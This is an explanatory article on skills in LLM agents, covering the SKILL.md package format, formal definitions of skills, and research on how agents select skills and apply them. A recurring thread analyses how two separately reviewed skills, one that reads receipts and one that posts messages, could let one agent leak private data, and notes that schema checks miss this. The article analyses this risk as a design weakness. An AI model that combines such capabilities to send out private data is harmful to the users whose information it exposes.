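# Skills and tools in LLM agents: what a skill adds, how skill libraries work, and why safe skills can combine unsafely

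## How an agent uses tools and where skills come in

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, where it observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Its actions are calls to tools, which are single operations with a fixed input and output format, such as reading a file or sending a message. Since late 2025, many agents have also used skills. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for a whole kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or preparing an expenses report. People write skills, publish them and install several in the same agent, which chooses among them as it works.

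### The loop and its tools

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop as it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime, meaning the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the model asks for a call, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The loop stops when the model answers without asking for another call. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write one pass as

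*oₜ → rₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁*

where *oₜ* is what the model observes at step *t*, *rₜ* is its reasoning and *aₜ* is the action it takes. The action produces the next observation.

The model can draw only on its training and the prompt. The prompt's size is limited by the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that the model can handle in one pass, counting both input and output. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and every result takes up space in the window. When Codex runs short of space, it replaces the history with a condensed version. Until then, a file that the agent read at the start stays in the prompt, even when the model writes its last message.

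A tool reaches the model as a short definition. For a file-reading tool it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Return the text of a file on this computer",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

To use the tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each argument, here a single piece of text giving the file's location. The arguments have types, so software can reject a malformed call before it runs. The runtime, not the model, opens the file and puts its contents into the context as the result. In Bolin's worked example, the model requests a command that prints README.md, and the next prompt contains both the request and the file's text, linked by a shared identifier.

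A tool for sending messages, such as `send_message`, has the same structure. It takes two text arguments, a destination and the message, and returns a confirmation. The two calls look much alike to the model, but `read_file` brings information in and `send_message` sends it out, usually irreversibly.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how servers describe the tools they offer and how applications list and call them. An agent that supports MCP can therefore use tools from any provider that follows the standard, without a custom connection for each one. *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, recommends but does not require that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks of private data. Protection can also differ between tools within one agent. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits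 file and network access, but tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

MCP has no session linking one call to the next. If a server stores a shopping basket, it returns an identifier for the basket, and the model has to copy that identifier into later calls. So when two tools have no other connection, the output of one reaches the other only if the model includes it in a call.

### What a tool leaves out

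Suppose someone asks an agent to prepare an expense report every month. It can read the receipts with `read_file`, but the tool's definition doesn't cover which folder they are in, whether breakfast on a hotel bill counts as a meal, what to do with an unreadable scan, or how to check the total. After working all of this out in March, the agent has to do it again in April because it starts with an empty context window, and it may reach different answers.

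An agent can have access to a tool without knowing when to use it, how to combine it with others, how to handle failures or how to validate the output. Zhou and colleagues call this the "procedural gap". MCP makes tools easier to reach but does not narrow the gap. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same type of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new.

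That is a little too strong. A model does not start from nothing each time, because training gives it plenty of general know-how about tasks such as debugging and expenses reports. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that such knowledge is static and often weak in specialised or fast-changing areas. Training may cover what an expenses report is, but it cannot cover one company's rule about hotel breakfasts if that rule was never published.

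The obvious remedy is to write the procedure down and have the agent read it. People did this well before products offered it as a feature, usually by leaving a text file in a project folder. This works for one procedure, but with twenty or fifty, someone has to paste in the right one each time, or all of them stay in the context window and leave less room for the task.

### The SKILL.md package

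Anthropic's answer came in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* presented skills as folders of instructions, scripts and other resources that Claude, the company's model, loads when a task calls for them. The format now has a published standard, Agent Skills' *Specification*, which asks for very little: a folder with a file named SKILL.md in it. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. An invented expenses skill might consist of these files:

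```
expenses/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── add_totals.py
└── references/
    └── travel-policy.md
```

and its SKILL.md might read:

```markdown
---
name: expenses
description: Reads receipts from local files and prepares a
  monthly expenses report. Use when the user mentions receipts,
  expenses or reimbursement.
---

1. Find this month's files in the receipts folder.
2. Read each receipt and note its date, amount and category.
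3. For hotels and flights, check references/travel-policy.md.
4. Run scripts/add_totals.py and list any receipt it rejects.
```

The part between the dashed lines is metadata. Only two fields are required: a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Below the metadata, the author can write anything. An optional field lists tools the skill may use without further approval, but it is experimental and support varies between agents. Another optional field can state that a skill needs network access, though according to the specification most skills don't need this field. Neither required field has to state which files a skill will read or where it will send data.

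The description is always visible to the model and the rest is not. The specification calls this arrangement progressive disclosure, and it has three levels:

| What enters the context | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description of every installed skill | At the start of the session | About 100 tokens per skill |
| The instructions in SKILL.md | When the agent chooses the skill | Under 5,000 tokens recommended |
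| Reference files, and the output of scripts | When the instructions call for them | Depends on the file or output |

With twenty skills installed, the descriptions take up about 2,000 tokens, while the full instructions would take up 100,000 if each set were at the recommended maximum length. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how a model uses a PDF skill. At the start, the context holds the skill's name and description and the user's request. The model selects the skill as relevant and reads its SKILL.md. That file refers to a second file about filling in forms, which the model opens only because this task involves a form. The skill also includes a script that lists all the fields in a PDF, and the model can run it without reading either the script or the PDF.

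The last step saves tokens, but it also lets the model run code it has never read. In ordinary use, the model sees only the instructions' description of a script and the script's output.

To use skills, an agent needs a computer to work on. In Anthropic's products, a skill is a directory on a virtual machine, and the model opens its files with ordinary terminal commands. The file system lets the model read only the documents it needs. The model can also run code for steps that suit a program better than a language model. For example, a script that adds up forty receipts gives the same answer every time and uses very little compute.

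Skills with scripts need such an environment, but skills that consist only of text can work without one. Willison (2025), in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, overstates the requirement by considering all skills entirely dependent on it. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* explains that if the model cannot read files, the developer can supply a dedicated tool that returns a skill's instructions, or place them directly in the prompt.

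What a skill can access also depends on where it runs. According to *Agent Skills*, Anthropic's documentation, skills that run through the company's programming interface have no network access. In Claude Code, its coding agent, they have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. The same script for posting messages to the internet would fail in the first product and work in the second, so inspecting the skill's folder isn't enough to tell whether the script will work.

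### Origins and support

The idea of a skill is much older than the SKILL.md format. ACT-R and Soar, two long-running computer models of human cognition, gave a formal account of procedural memory, which is memory for how to do things rather than for facts. ACT-R represents it as rules that pair a condition with an action. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, Richard Sutton and colleagues defined an option as a triple (*I*, *π*, *β*): the situations in which it may start, the policy it follows once started, and the condition under which it stops. Jiang and colleagues build their four-part definition of a skill on this triple, adding an interface through which other software can call the skill. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, applied the idea to language models. It gave itself harder and harder tasks, and when it completed a new one, it stored the code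 that had worked as a function to call again later. Voyager wrote these functions for its own use, whereas anyone with a text editor can write a SKILL.md package and pass it to a stranger's agent.

That last possibility depends on many agents accepting the same format, and they do. Willison pointed out on the day of the launch that skills weren't tied to Claude, because a user could point another company's agent to a skill folder and ask it to follow the instructions. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on December 18, 2025. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI was missing from the first list of adopters but had been added by December 20. A 2026 version of Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* lists 33 products, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's VS Code, Mistral's Vibe, and data tools from Databricks and Snowflake.

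The newest step is to package skills with tools. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a standard for bundling skills and MCP servers into one plugin, so a single installation can add both a procedure and the access it needs. GitHub's example combines instructions for deploying software with the connection that does the deploying. GitHub published the standard in August with Amazon Web Services, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google helps maintain it.

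### Two skills in one agent

A second invented example, alongside the expenses skill above, is a posting skill that sends the text it is given to an outside service, such as a team's chat platform. It reads no files, whereas the expenses skill reads local files but sends nothing anywhere.

Anthropic advises installing skills from trusted sources and auditing any from less trusted sources by reading their files, with particular attention to code dependencies and connections to unfamiliar network addresses. A sensible reviewer who followed this advice would approve both the expenses skill and the posting skill. The expenses skill contains a procedure for adding up receipts. The posting skill contacts an outside service, but that is its stated purpose, and it cannot access anything private.

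Now the user installs both skills in the same agent and asks it to prepare this month's expenses and post a short update for the team. Anthropic advertises this kind of use, writing in its announcement that "Skills stack together" and that Claude works out which ones a task needs. By the time the agent writes the update, its context window holds both sets of instructions and the text of every receipt, including card numbers, a home address and perhaps a bill from a clinic. Neither package contains an instruction for or against posting this information, because the developer of the expenses skill had no reason to think about posting, and the developer of the posting skill didn't know about the receipts.

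The user's agent may well write a harmless update, but it can now both read and send, which neither of the skills the reviewer approved can do alone. How can skills that each pass inspection cause harm when one agent uses them together, and what kind of check would catch this beforehand?

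## What separates a skill from a tool

A reviewer who wants to know what the expenses skill can do must first decide what belongs to it. The folder is an unreliable guide, because the SKILL.md format lets an author write almost anything below the metadata. Jiang and colleagues give the most explicit definition, which has four parts:

*S = (C, π, T, R)*

*C* is the applicability condition, *π* the procedure (called the policy in the literature), *T* the termination condition and *R* the interface. The first three are functions whose types specify which inputs they can use. In the table below, *O* stands for what the agent can observe, *G* for its possible goals, *H* for the history of observations and actions so far, *A* for basic actions such as tool calls, and *Σ* for the library of other skills.

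| Part | Type | In the expenses skill |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | *O × G → {0, 1}* | 1 if the user wants a monthly report made from receipts, otherwise 0 |
| *π* | *O × H → A ∪ Σ* | Read the next receipt; for a hotel bill, open the travel policy; after the last receipt, run `add_totals.py` |
| *T* | *O × H × G → {0, 1}* | 1 once the report accounts for every receipt, or if the folder turns out to be empty, otherwise 0 |
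| *R* | *(name, params, returns)* | Name: `expenses`. Parameter: a month. Returns: a report and a list of rejected receipts |

Because *π* takes the history as an input, the procedure can depend on what has already happened, such as whether an earlier scan was unreadable. *π* outputs either an action or another skill, so skills can nest inside each other. For example, if the expenses skill finds a receipt in yen, it could call a currency skill and resume when that skill stops. Jiang and colleagues treat *C* as a yes or no for simplicity, but many systems compute a score and apply a threshold.

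Half of that table is not in the SKILL.md file shown earlier, which doesn't mention empty folders or list the month as a parameter.

### Taking the parts away

Jiang and colleagues justify the four parts by removing them one at a time. Without *C*, nothing triggers the procedure, so the user has to remember to ask for the expenses skill by name. Without *π*, the skill has a label but nothing to execute. Without *T*, a caller has no signal to resume, and a skill waiting for the month's total cannot distinguish a finished report from one that covers half the receipts. Without *R*, the agent still has the know-how, but other software cannot call it. For example, a scheduler could not start the skill on the first of each month and pass it the month as an argument.

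This shows that each part has a function, but not that the skill itself must perform it. Jiang and colleagues concede that in some systems a separate orchestrator supplies *C* and *T*, in which case the four parts describe a logical interface, regardless of where each function is implemented.

A skill also seems able to work without a *C* of its own if its caller has good enough judgement. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) built a library of Python skills for NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Every skill can start in any situation, so *C* always returns 1, and a language model decides which skill to call. Averaged over 14 models, agents restricted to 78 of these skills got about 2% of the way through the game, compared with 0.7% for agents restricted to single game commands. The agents using skills also cost 86% less per game to run.

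### What the interface adds to an option

*C*, *π* and *T* correspond to the initiation set, policy and termination function of an option in reinforcement learning, with two small differences. The initiation set contains only the states where an option may start, whereas *C* also depends on the goal. The termination function gives a probability of stopping, whereas *T* gives a yes or no.

The larger difference is *R*, the explicit interface. According to Jiang and colleagues, a higher-level policy picks options implicitly, so options need no name or list of parameters. An LLM agent usually has to write the name of the skill it wants to use. Even so, an LLM agent's skills can be defined without *R*. *Skill-Pro* (2026) defines a skill as an activation condition, a procedure and a termination condition, and leaves the choice between skills to a selection policy in the same system. Both conditions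 are written in natural language. That seems fine as long as one system holds both the skills and the policy. An explicit interface matters more when a stranger wrote the skill, or when the caller is a program that can't read prose.

The options framework also shows why the four-part definition does not exclude tools by itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a primitive action is an option that lasts exactly one step. `read_file` meets all four parts of the definition because it can start at any time, takes one action, then stops, and has a name and a typed parameter. Similarly, the NetHack library's runtime registers single game commands as one-step strategies and handles them with the same mechanisms as skills.

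Jiang and colleagues exclude tools in a separate statement, which describes a tool as an atomic primitive with a fixed interface and "no internal decision-making". The boundary between a skill and a tool therefore depends mainly on *π*, and on whether any decision is made between the call and the return.

Jiang and colleagues liken *C* and *T* to the preconditions and effects of classical planning, where each action lists what must hold before it and what will hold after it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on robots, warns against treating the two pairs as interchangeable, because a skill may stop after succeeding, failing or running out of time. The warning is right and agrees with the definition of *T*, which covers completion "successfully or not". When the expenses skill stops, its caller learns only that it has stopped, unless the return value or a skill contract provides more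 information.

### Plans, memories and templates

Besides tools, an agent's context may contain plans, memories and prompt templates. These are usually text, so they can look just like a skill. The comparison below follows Jiang and colleagues, with examples from the expenses task.

| | Example | Unit of reuse | Execution | What one can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | `read_file` | A single call | Runs once and keeps no state | Whether inputs and outputs fit the schema |
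| Plan | "Flights first today, then hotels" | One task's breakdown, rarely reused | Guides reasoning once | Whether the steps are consistent |
| Episodic memory | "The March hotel scan was unreadable" | A stored observation | The agent retrieves it and nothing runs | Whether it is relevant and recent |
| Prompt template | A cover note with blanks for month and total | A piece of text | Enters the context window | The quality of the output |
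| Skill | `expenses` | A procedure for a kind of task | Runs over several steps, then ends | Whether the outcome is correct and safe |

A plan may select the expenses skill, but the plan normally disappears when the session ends. A template may form part of *π*, though on its own it has no applicability condition, stopping point or callable interface.

Some experimental evidence supports the distinction between skills and memories. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared agents that had skills with agents that had workflow memories, both built from the same past runs. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of cases with skills, 55.9% with memories, and 59.1% with neither. The gain from skills over no help is modest, and the size of their advantage over memories is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.4 percentage points. In 65.7% of the cases labelled for how a skill helped, it kept the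 agent to a good procedure (which setup steps to run, which checks to make), and in only 4.5% did it mainly supply knowledge. This fits the idea that a skill is knowledge of how to act.

The table's last column bears most directly on safety. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) marks typed tools as verifiable before use and skills as only partly so. For tools, "verifiable" here means only that the format of a call can be checked. A schema check on `send_message` confirms that the call contains a destination and a message, both in text, so it would pass a message containing someone's clinic bill.

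### Cases near the boundary

A database query wrapped in code that retries when the connection fails is a single-tool skill in Jiang and colleagues' classification. Their own example is a database skill that handles variation in how the data is organised. Badhe and colleagues treat web search the same way. The plain search endpoint is a tool, but it becomes a skill when wrapped in logic that inspects error codes, falls back to archived copies and parses the pages.

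Whether the wrapper counts as a skill depends on *π*, since the wrapper chooses its next step based on what just happened. But even three blind retries depend on history, because the code has to detect that the last attempt failed. Ordinary networking software does this all the time, and nobody calls it a skill. A wrapper that reads an error message and rewrites the query clearly does more, but the definition gives no threshold between the two.

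A tool call can hide much more than retries. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system in which a language model controls a robot by calling tools for navigation and manipulation. One call may run an entire learned control policy, which the model's loop reaches only through the tool's interface. A `research` tool could likewise hide a second agent that works on a question for an hour.

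Such a tool makes many decisions internally, so it isn't a tool by Jiang and colleagues' standard, though its schema may look no different from that of `read_file`. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts by scope instead: a tool is a single function call, a skill is a coherent capability, and an agent is an autonomous entity with several skills. Under that scheme, the `research` tool is an agent that its caller sees as a tool. Inspecting *π* would reveal the agent, but the caller can't see *π*. Someone who approves tools by reading their schemas will therefore approve `research` on the same evidence as `read_file`.

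A SKILL.md file that contains only style rules, such as "use British spelling and no exclamation marks", meets the published specification. In *Workflow-to-Skill*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) sort skills into eight types according to which of three components they have: a multi-step workflow, rules for carrying it out, and attachments such as tools or templates. They call the type with none of these a "prompt fragment", and their example is a skill for Shakespearean English. Yet they also write in their introduction that a skill is not merely a prompt fragment, so the paper does not clearly settle whether a file of style rules counts as a skill.

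Badhe and colleagues require a skill to be a separate package, to load on demand and to encode how to carry out a task. A standing instruction to answer in a particular format doesn't qualify because it is always in the prompt. The packaged style file does load on demand, but it doesn't encode a procedure. Under the four-part definition, its description supplies *C* and its name supplies some of *R*, but it lacks *T* because an agent never finishes using British spelling. By that reading the file is a prompt template. Adding a single line ("rewrite the draft, check each sentence against these rules, then stop") would turn it into a skill, so we probably shouldn't rely much on this classification.

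Papers disagree on whether to call a saved code function a skill or a tool. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, called its saved functions skills, while CREATOR, a system in which a language model also writes functions as it needs them, calls them tools. A function has *R*, its signature, and *T*, the point at which it returns, so whether it counts as a skill depends on *C* and *π*. Voyager's functions had at least a rough *C*, because they were indexed by descriptions that helped the agent find the right one for a new task. Functions differ more in *π*. The NetHack function `explore` takes in new observations as it runs and adapts to them, whereas `add_totals.py` turns a list of amounts into a sum. `explore` is therefore a skill, and `add_totals.py` is better seen as one step in the expenses skill's procedure.

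Cupiał and colleagues define a skill differently, as a policy that acts in the same environment as its controller. They explicitly distinguish skills from tools and Markdown instruction files, so under their definition `explore` is a skill but the expenses folder is not.

Some jobs can be handled by either a tool or a skill. *ASTER* (2026), an agent toolkit for research on planets outside the solar system, first included a dedicated tool for drawing corner plots, grids of charts that show how several estimated quantities vary together. Its developers later preferred to let the agent write the plotting code itself, guided by a skill on good practice and style. The plots were the same, but the model now decided details that a programmer had previously fixed in advance. The developers still favour tools where reliability or safety is at stake, or where agents keep failing at a recurring task.

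### The dispute over the boundary

For Zhou and colleagues, a tool specifies what can be done and a skill adds how to do it. This is a good rule of thumb, and it classifies `read_file` and the expenses skill sensibly. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues more radically that skills differ from tools because a skill "provides no runtime to call". Of the 163 skills for scientific work in its library, 58 include no executable code, so the agent has to carry out their written procedures itself. If this view is right, a callable interface is not part of what makes something a skill, and *R* should be dropped from the definition.

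Badhe and colleagues, by contrast, list tool and API calling as one of five types of skill. Their examples include Toolformer, a method that trains a model to insert API calls into its own text. This is hard to reconcile with their requirement that people be able to write and update a skill without altering the model's weights, since training alters the weights. Jiang and colleagues cite Toolformer as an example of tool use, which seems the better description. Badhe and colleagues' web search example, in which the endpoint is a tool and the wrapper with recovery logic is a skill, is a more reliable guide to their view than their list of types.

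The definitions differ in which parts they include. Zhou and colleagues list an instruction document, supporting resources and applicability conditions, but add that a system need not have all of these. Badhe and colleagues list six parts, including tools and intended effects, but no termination condition or callable interface. *Skill-Pro* includes a termination condition but no callable interface. All of these definitions have some equivalent of *C* and *π*, but only some include *T* or *R*.

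Real packages follow the same pattern. The Agent Skills format uses the description as *C* and the body as *π*, and has no fields for a termination condition, parameters or a return type. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) examined the bodies of 238 SKILL.md files, each from a different popular repository, and sorted their sections by content. Step-by-step instructions appeared in 49.2% of the files, guidance on the final output in 21.9% and a checklist to complete before finishing in 12.6%. None of the 44 kinds of section they found was a stopping condition.

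Other studies report higher counts. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that 73.7% of software-engineering skills cover verification, and *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) found that 63.0% of 878 cybersecurity skills name an output. The studies sampled different skills, and Hong and colleagues counted by section, so they may have missed checks mentioned within a list of steps. But naming an output is much less precise than specifying its type, and a skill can include a way to verify success without defining when the agent should give up.

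This supports the objection that the four-part definition describes a role more than a file. When an agent activates the expenses package, the runtime puts the instructions into the context window. The host model (the language model that reads the skills and decides what to do) then works through them, decides when it has finished and chooses what answer to write. The package itself doesn't run or return a report, so the package, the model and the runtime fill the role together. Jiang and colleagues largely accept this when they allow *C* and *T* to be outside the skill.

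The definition is still useful as a list of what an author might have left unstated, and authors can write those things down. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep, a system that stores each skill as a structured contract, with fields including completion criteria and stop conditions, and generates a SKILL.md package from it. The generated SKILL.md file has an ordinary heading for termination conditions.

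*Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) offers a test that depends less on the file's contents. It compares skills with other ways of shaping an agent's behaviour, such as tool connections and hooks (code that the runtime runs automatically at set points), by asking who decides that a mechanism runs and what it guarantees. The host model decides whether to load a SKILL.md package, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow every step. This test seems more practical for a reviewer. The expenses folder shows when the skill should apply and what steps it recommends, but unless the skill's author specified a return type, the host model decides whether the next skill receives a single total or the full text of every receipt.

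## How an agent decides that a skill applies

An agent might have twenty skills installed, including the expenses skill and the posting skill. If a user asks it to prepare this month's expenses and post a short update for the team, the agent has to choose the one or two skills that fit, using only their names and descriptions.

In many coding agents, the host model decides whether a skill applies by reading the skill's description. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents that work this way: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. In this case, the model notices that one description mentions expenses, judges that it matches the request, loads the file and starts on step 1. When it gets to the team update, it does the same with the posting skill.

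Many thousands of skill descriptions will not fit in a prompt, so software has to search a library of that size first, often using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for every description in advance and one for the request when it arrives, then measures how close the request's embedding is to each of the others. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, retrieved its saved functions this way. A system can also combine search with the agent's own choice. SkillRouter, a retrieval system that Lee and colleagues discuss, picks out and reranks a few candidates, and the agent then reads their descriptions and decides which to load.

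### From a score to a yes or no

The applicability condition *C* returns 1 or 0, but embedding similarity is a matter of degree. If *c(o, g)* is a skill's score for observation *o* and goal *g*, a threshold *θ* turns it into a yes or no:

*C(o, g) = 1 if c(o, g) ≥ θ, otherwise 0*

With invented scores for the request above, three thresholds give three different results:

| Skill | Score | *θ* = 0.5 | *θ* = 0.6 | *θ* = 0.7 |
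|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | 0.82 | loads | loads | loads |
| Posting | 0.64 | loads | loads | missed |
| Travel booking | 0.55 | loads wrongly | stays out | stays out |
| Calendar | 0.31 | stays out | stays out | stays out |

A threshold of 0.6 works for this request, but the next request may need a different one. Lowering *θ* reduces misses but causes more wrong activations, and raising it does the opposite. If the agent misses the expenses skill, it may get the hotel breakfasts wrong. If it wrongly loads a skill that makes payments, it could do much more damage, so a single threshold for the whole library is probably a poor idea.

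Many systems rank the installed skills and take the top few. Ranking alone always returns something, even when the user wants a poem and no installed skill involves poetry, so a later step must be able to reject all the candidates.

When the host model chooses a skill by reading, researchers can run the same trial many times and measure how often it invokes a relevant one, but they have no score to inspect and no *θ* to adjust. Lee and colleagues have designed a study of 20,400 trials to measure this rate. The study will also test whether instructions such as "You must use available skills" make agents invoke irrelevant skills as well as relevant ones.

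### Preconditions that a program can check

Classical planning, an older branch of AI, handles applicability without any judgement of meaning. In STRIPS, a planning formalism from the early 1970s, the state of the world is a set of facts, and so are an action's preconditions:

```
action:         add_to_report(r)
preconditions:  receipt(r), readable(r), dated_this_month(r)
effect:         in_report(r)
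```

An action applies if all its preconditions are in the current set of facts. A program can check this with a lookup that gives the same result every time and identifies any missing fact. Hierarchical task networks extend the idea to whole tasks. A method breaks a task such as "prepare the report" into subtasks, and its preconditions state when the method can be used.

As Jiang and colleagues point out, these formalisms assume a symbolic state, whereas an LLM agent's skills work from observations in ordinary language. Some component has to look at a blurry scan and decide whether `readable(r)` is true. Deciding whether the user wants a monthly report is harder still, because it means interpreting what the user typed. The check in planning is reliable because it assumes this interpretation has already happened. Some current systems do keep explicit conditions. *SkillOps* (2026), a paper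 on maintaining skill libraries, describes one that uses structured contracts and makes no language-model calls per task.

### Activation conditions that improve with use

*Skill-Pro* keeps each skill's activation condition in ordinary language but has the system revise it from experience. One of its skills for the code-breaking game Mastermind applies at the start, before any feedback has arrived. Whenever a skill ends, a selection policy compares the current state with every activation condition and picks the closest match, using either embeddings or a language model as judge. A variant takes the *k* closest matches and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Because the closest match may still be a poor fit, the prompt requires the model to state whether the skill fits before applying it.

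After a batch of games, a language model reads each run in which a skill was active and attributes the result to the skill's activation condition, procedure or termination condition. If the skill started in the wrong situation, the model suggests new wording for the activation condition. In one run the agent kept repeating old guesses, so the model added a record of past guesses to the procedure and left the activation condition unchanged. Another model call merges the suggestions from many runs into a revised skill *S′*.

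The revision then has to pass a test against the old runs. For each past action *aₜ*, the system computes

*ρₜ = P(aₜ | oₜ, S′) / P(aₜ | oₜ, S)*

which is how much more likely the model would have been to take that action with the revised skill than with the old one. Let *vₜ* be the amount by which the reward from step *t* onwards beat the running average. The revision's score is the average over all steps of

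*min(ρₜvₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)vₜ)*

where "clip" keeps *ρₜ* within a small distance *ε* of 1, so that a revision gains no extra credit for departing radically from the old behaviour. The system generates several revisions and admits the best one if its score is positive. In effect, a revision passes if it makes the actions that went well more likely.

On Mastermind, agents with these skills earned an average return of 0.606, compared with 0.388 for agents without any memory and 0.577 for the best rival memory system. The return was 0.482 when the initial skills were left unrevised and 0.453 when the system accepted every revision without the test, so untested revisions were slightly worse than no revisions. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the success rate on the training tasks was 90.0%, compared with 70.0% for the best rival. The lead was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, at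 90.9% against 90.0%, and a rival did better on the hardest version of Mastermind.

*Skill-Pro* also reports a reuse rate of 92.5%, compared with 34.9% for its closest rival. The rate is the share of stored items that the agent used at least once. The store held only about eight skills (816 tokens at about 102 per skill), and using nearly all of eight skills is much easier than using nearly all of a large archive of past runs. The rate also doesn't show whether the agent used the skills at the right moments. The experiments kept the selection rule fixed, so they support revising skills from experience more than any particular way of choosing among them.

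### How to present the chosen skill

Once the agent has chosen a skill, the skill's full text usually goes into the context. *SKILLALIGN* (Ren, Kang and Zhang, 2026) questions this step and examines how a chosen skill should condition the agent for a given task. It compares five options: the full document, a short hint, a compressed summary of uses and risks, an ordered workflow, and nothing. For each task, it keeps the model and the candidate skills the same and changes only the form in which the skill is given.

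They tested three models on 140 ALFWorld episodes and 94 technical tasks. For each task, embedding search picked the top five or eight skills from a library of 1,000. Two of the six combinations of model and benchmark came out as follows:

| Form | ALFWorld success, MiniMax-M2.7 | Tokens | Technical tasks, average reward, GPT-5.3-Codex | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.7% | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
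| Hint | 75.0% | 80 | 28.9 | 130 |
| Compressed | 69.3% | 300 | 32.2 | 550 |
| Workflow | 64.3% | 1,500 | 29.6 | 2,900 |
| Full | 73.6% | 4,700 | 31.8 | 9,000 |

On ALFWorld, the hint beat the full text by two episodes out of 140, which is too small a difference to conclude that hints work better. The more useful result is that an 80-token hint did about as well as 4,700 tokens of instructions. The technical tasks seem to need more detail. On those tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 did worse with a hint, a workflow or the full text than with no skill at all, even though the search had selected the skills as relevant.

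Ren and colleagues also trained a small model to choose the form for each task. It reached 78.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 75.0% for the best single form and 92.9% for a perfect choice made with hindsight. Some of the gap between the model and the perfect choice may be luck, because picking the best run after seeing the results also favors runs that happened to go well.

Shortening a skill can remove something the task needs. Human annotators found such omissions in 3.3% of the hints, 5.0% of the compressed summaries and 6.7% of the workflows. Ren and colleagues suggest checking the short versions in safety-sensitive uses and falling back to the full text when necessary.

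### Skills that never trigger

None of this matters if the agent never opens the skill. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, measured how often that happens, using 79 real skills and 177 tasks, each written to fall within the scope of one skill. The agent saw only the skill's name, short description and location. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model opened the relevant skill in two coding agents:

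| Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 88.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 68.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 65.0% |

When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 opened a skill in Claude Code, they followed its steps about as faithfully as the strongest models. Their main weakness was recognising that a skill applied. Putting a skill's full text in the prompt from the start made skills trigger more often, especially those with abstract names such as `tdd`.

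*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) found an even larger difference between models. With the same skills available in Codex, GPT-5.5 used skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. The paper concludes that the surrounding software has limited influence on whether a model uses a skill, but the table above suggests otherwise, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate doubled between Claude Code and Codex. The audits may have been a task for which DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost never used skills, whatever software it ran in.

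Poor descriptions are a common cause of missed skills. *Skilldex* (2026), which presents a package manager for skills, attributes these misses mainly to descriptions that are too short or too generic. Lee and colleagues cite a sample from public GitHub repositories in which 26.4% of skills had no description that an agent could use to select them. Occasionally, a model asks for a skill that doesn't exist. In one run that *MedSkill-E²* (2026) reports, an agent requested an invented medical calculator, received an error and answered without looking for the real one.

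The more skills a job needs, the more likely an agent is to miss at least one. Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent has one chance to invoke each of four needed skills, and invokes each independently with probability 0.6, it invokes all four only 13% of the time.

### Skills that trigger too widely

The chance of a wrong activation also grows with the number of installed skills. Suppose 20 irrelevant skills are installed and each fires wrongly on 2% of requests, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fires on a given request is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 50 such skills, it is about 64%. To keep it at 5% with 20 skills, each could fire wrongly on only about 0.26% of requests.

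The calculation fits a system that scores each skill separately against a threshold. It fits less well when a model reads all the descriptions together, because one choice then affects the others. Mistakes also tend to cluster: one ambiguous request may wrongly trigger several similar skills, while most requests wrongly trigger none. At the same average error rate of 2%, clustering lowers the chance that a request causes at least one error. But a per-skill error rate that looks negligible in testing can still cause frequent errors in a full library.

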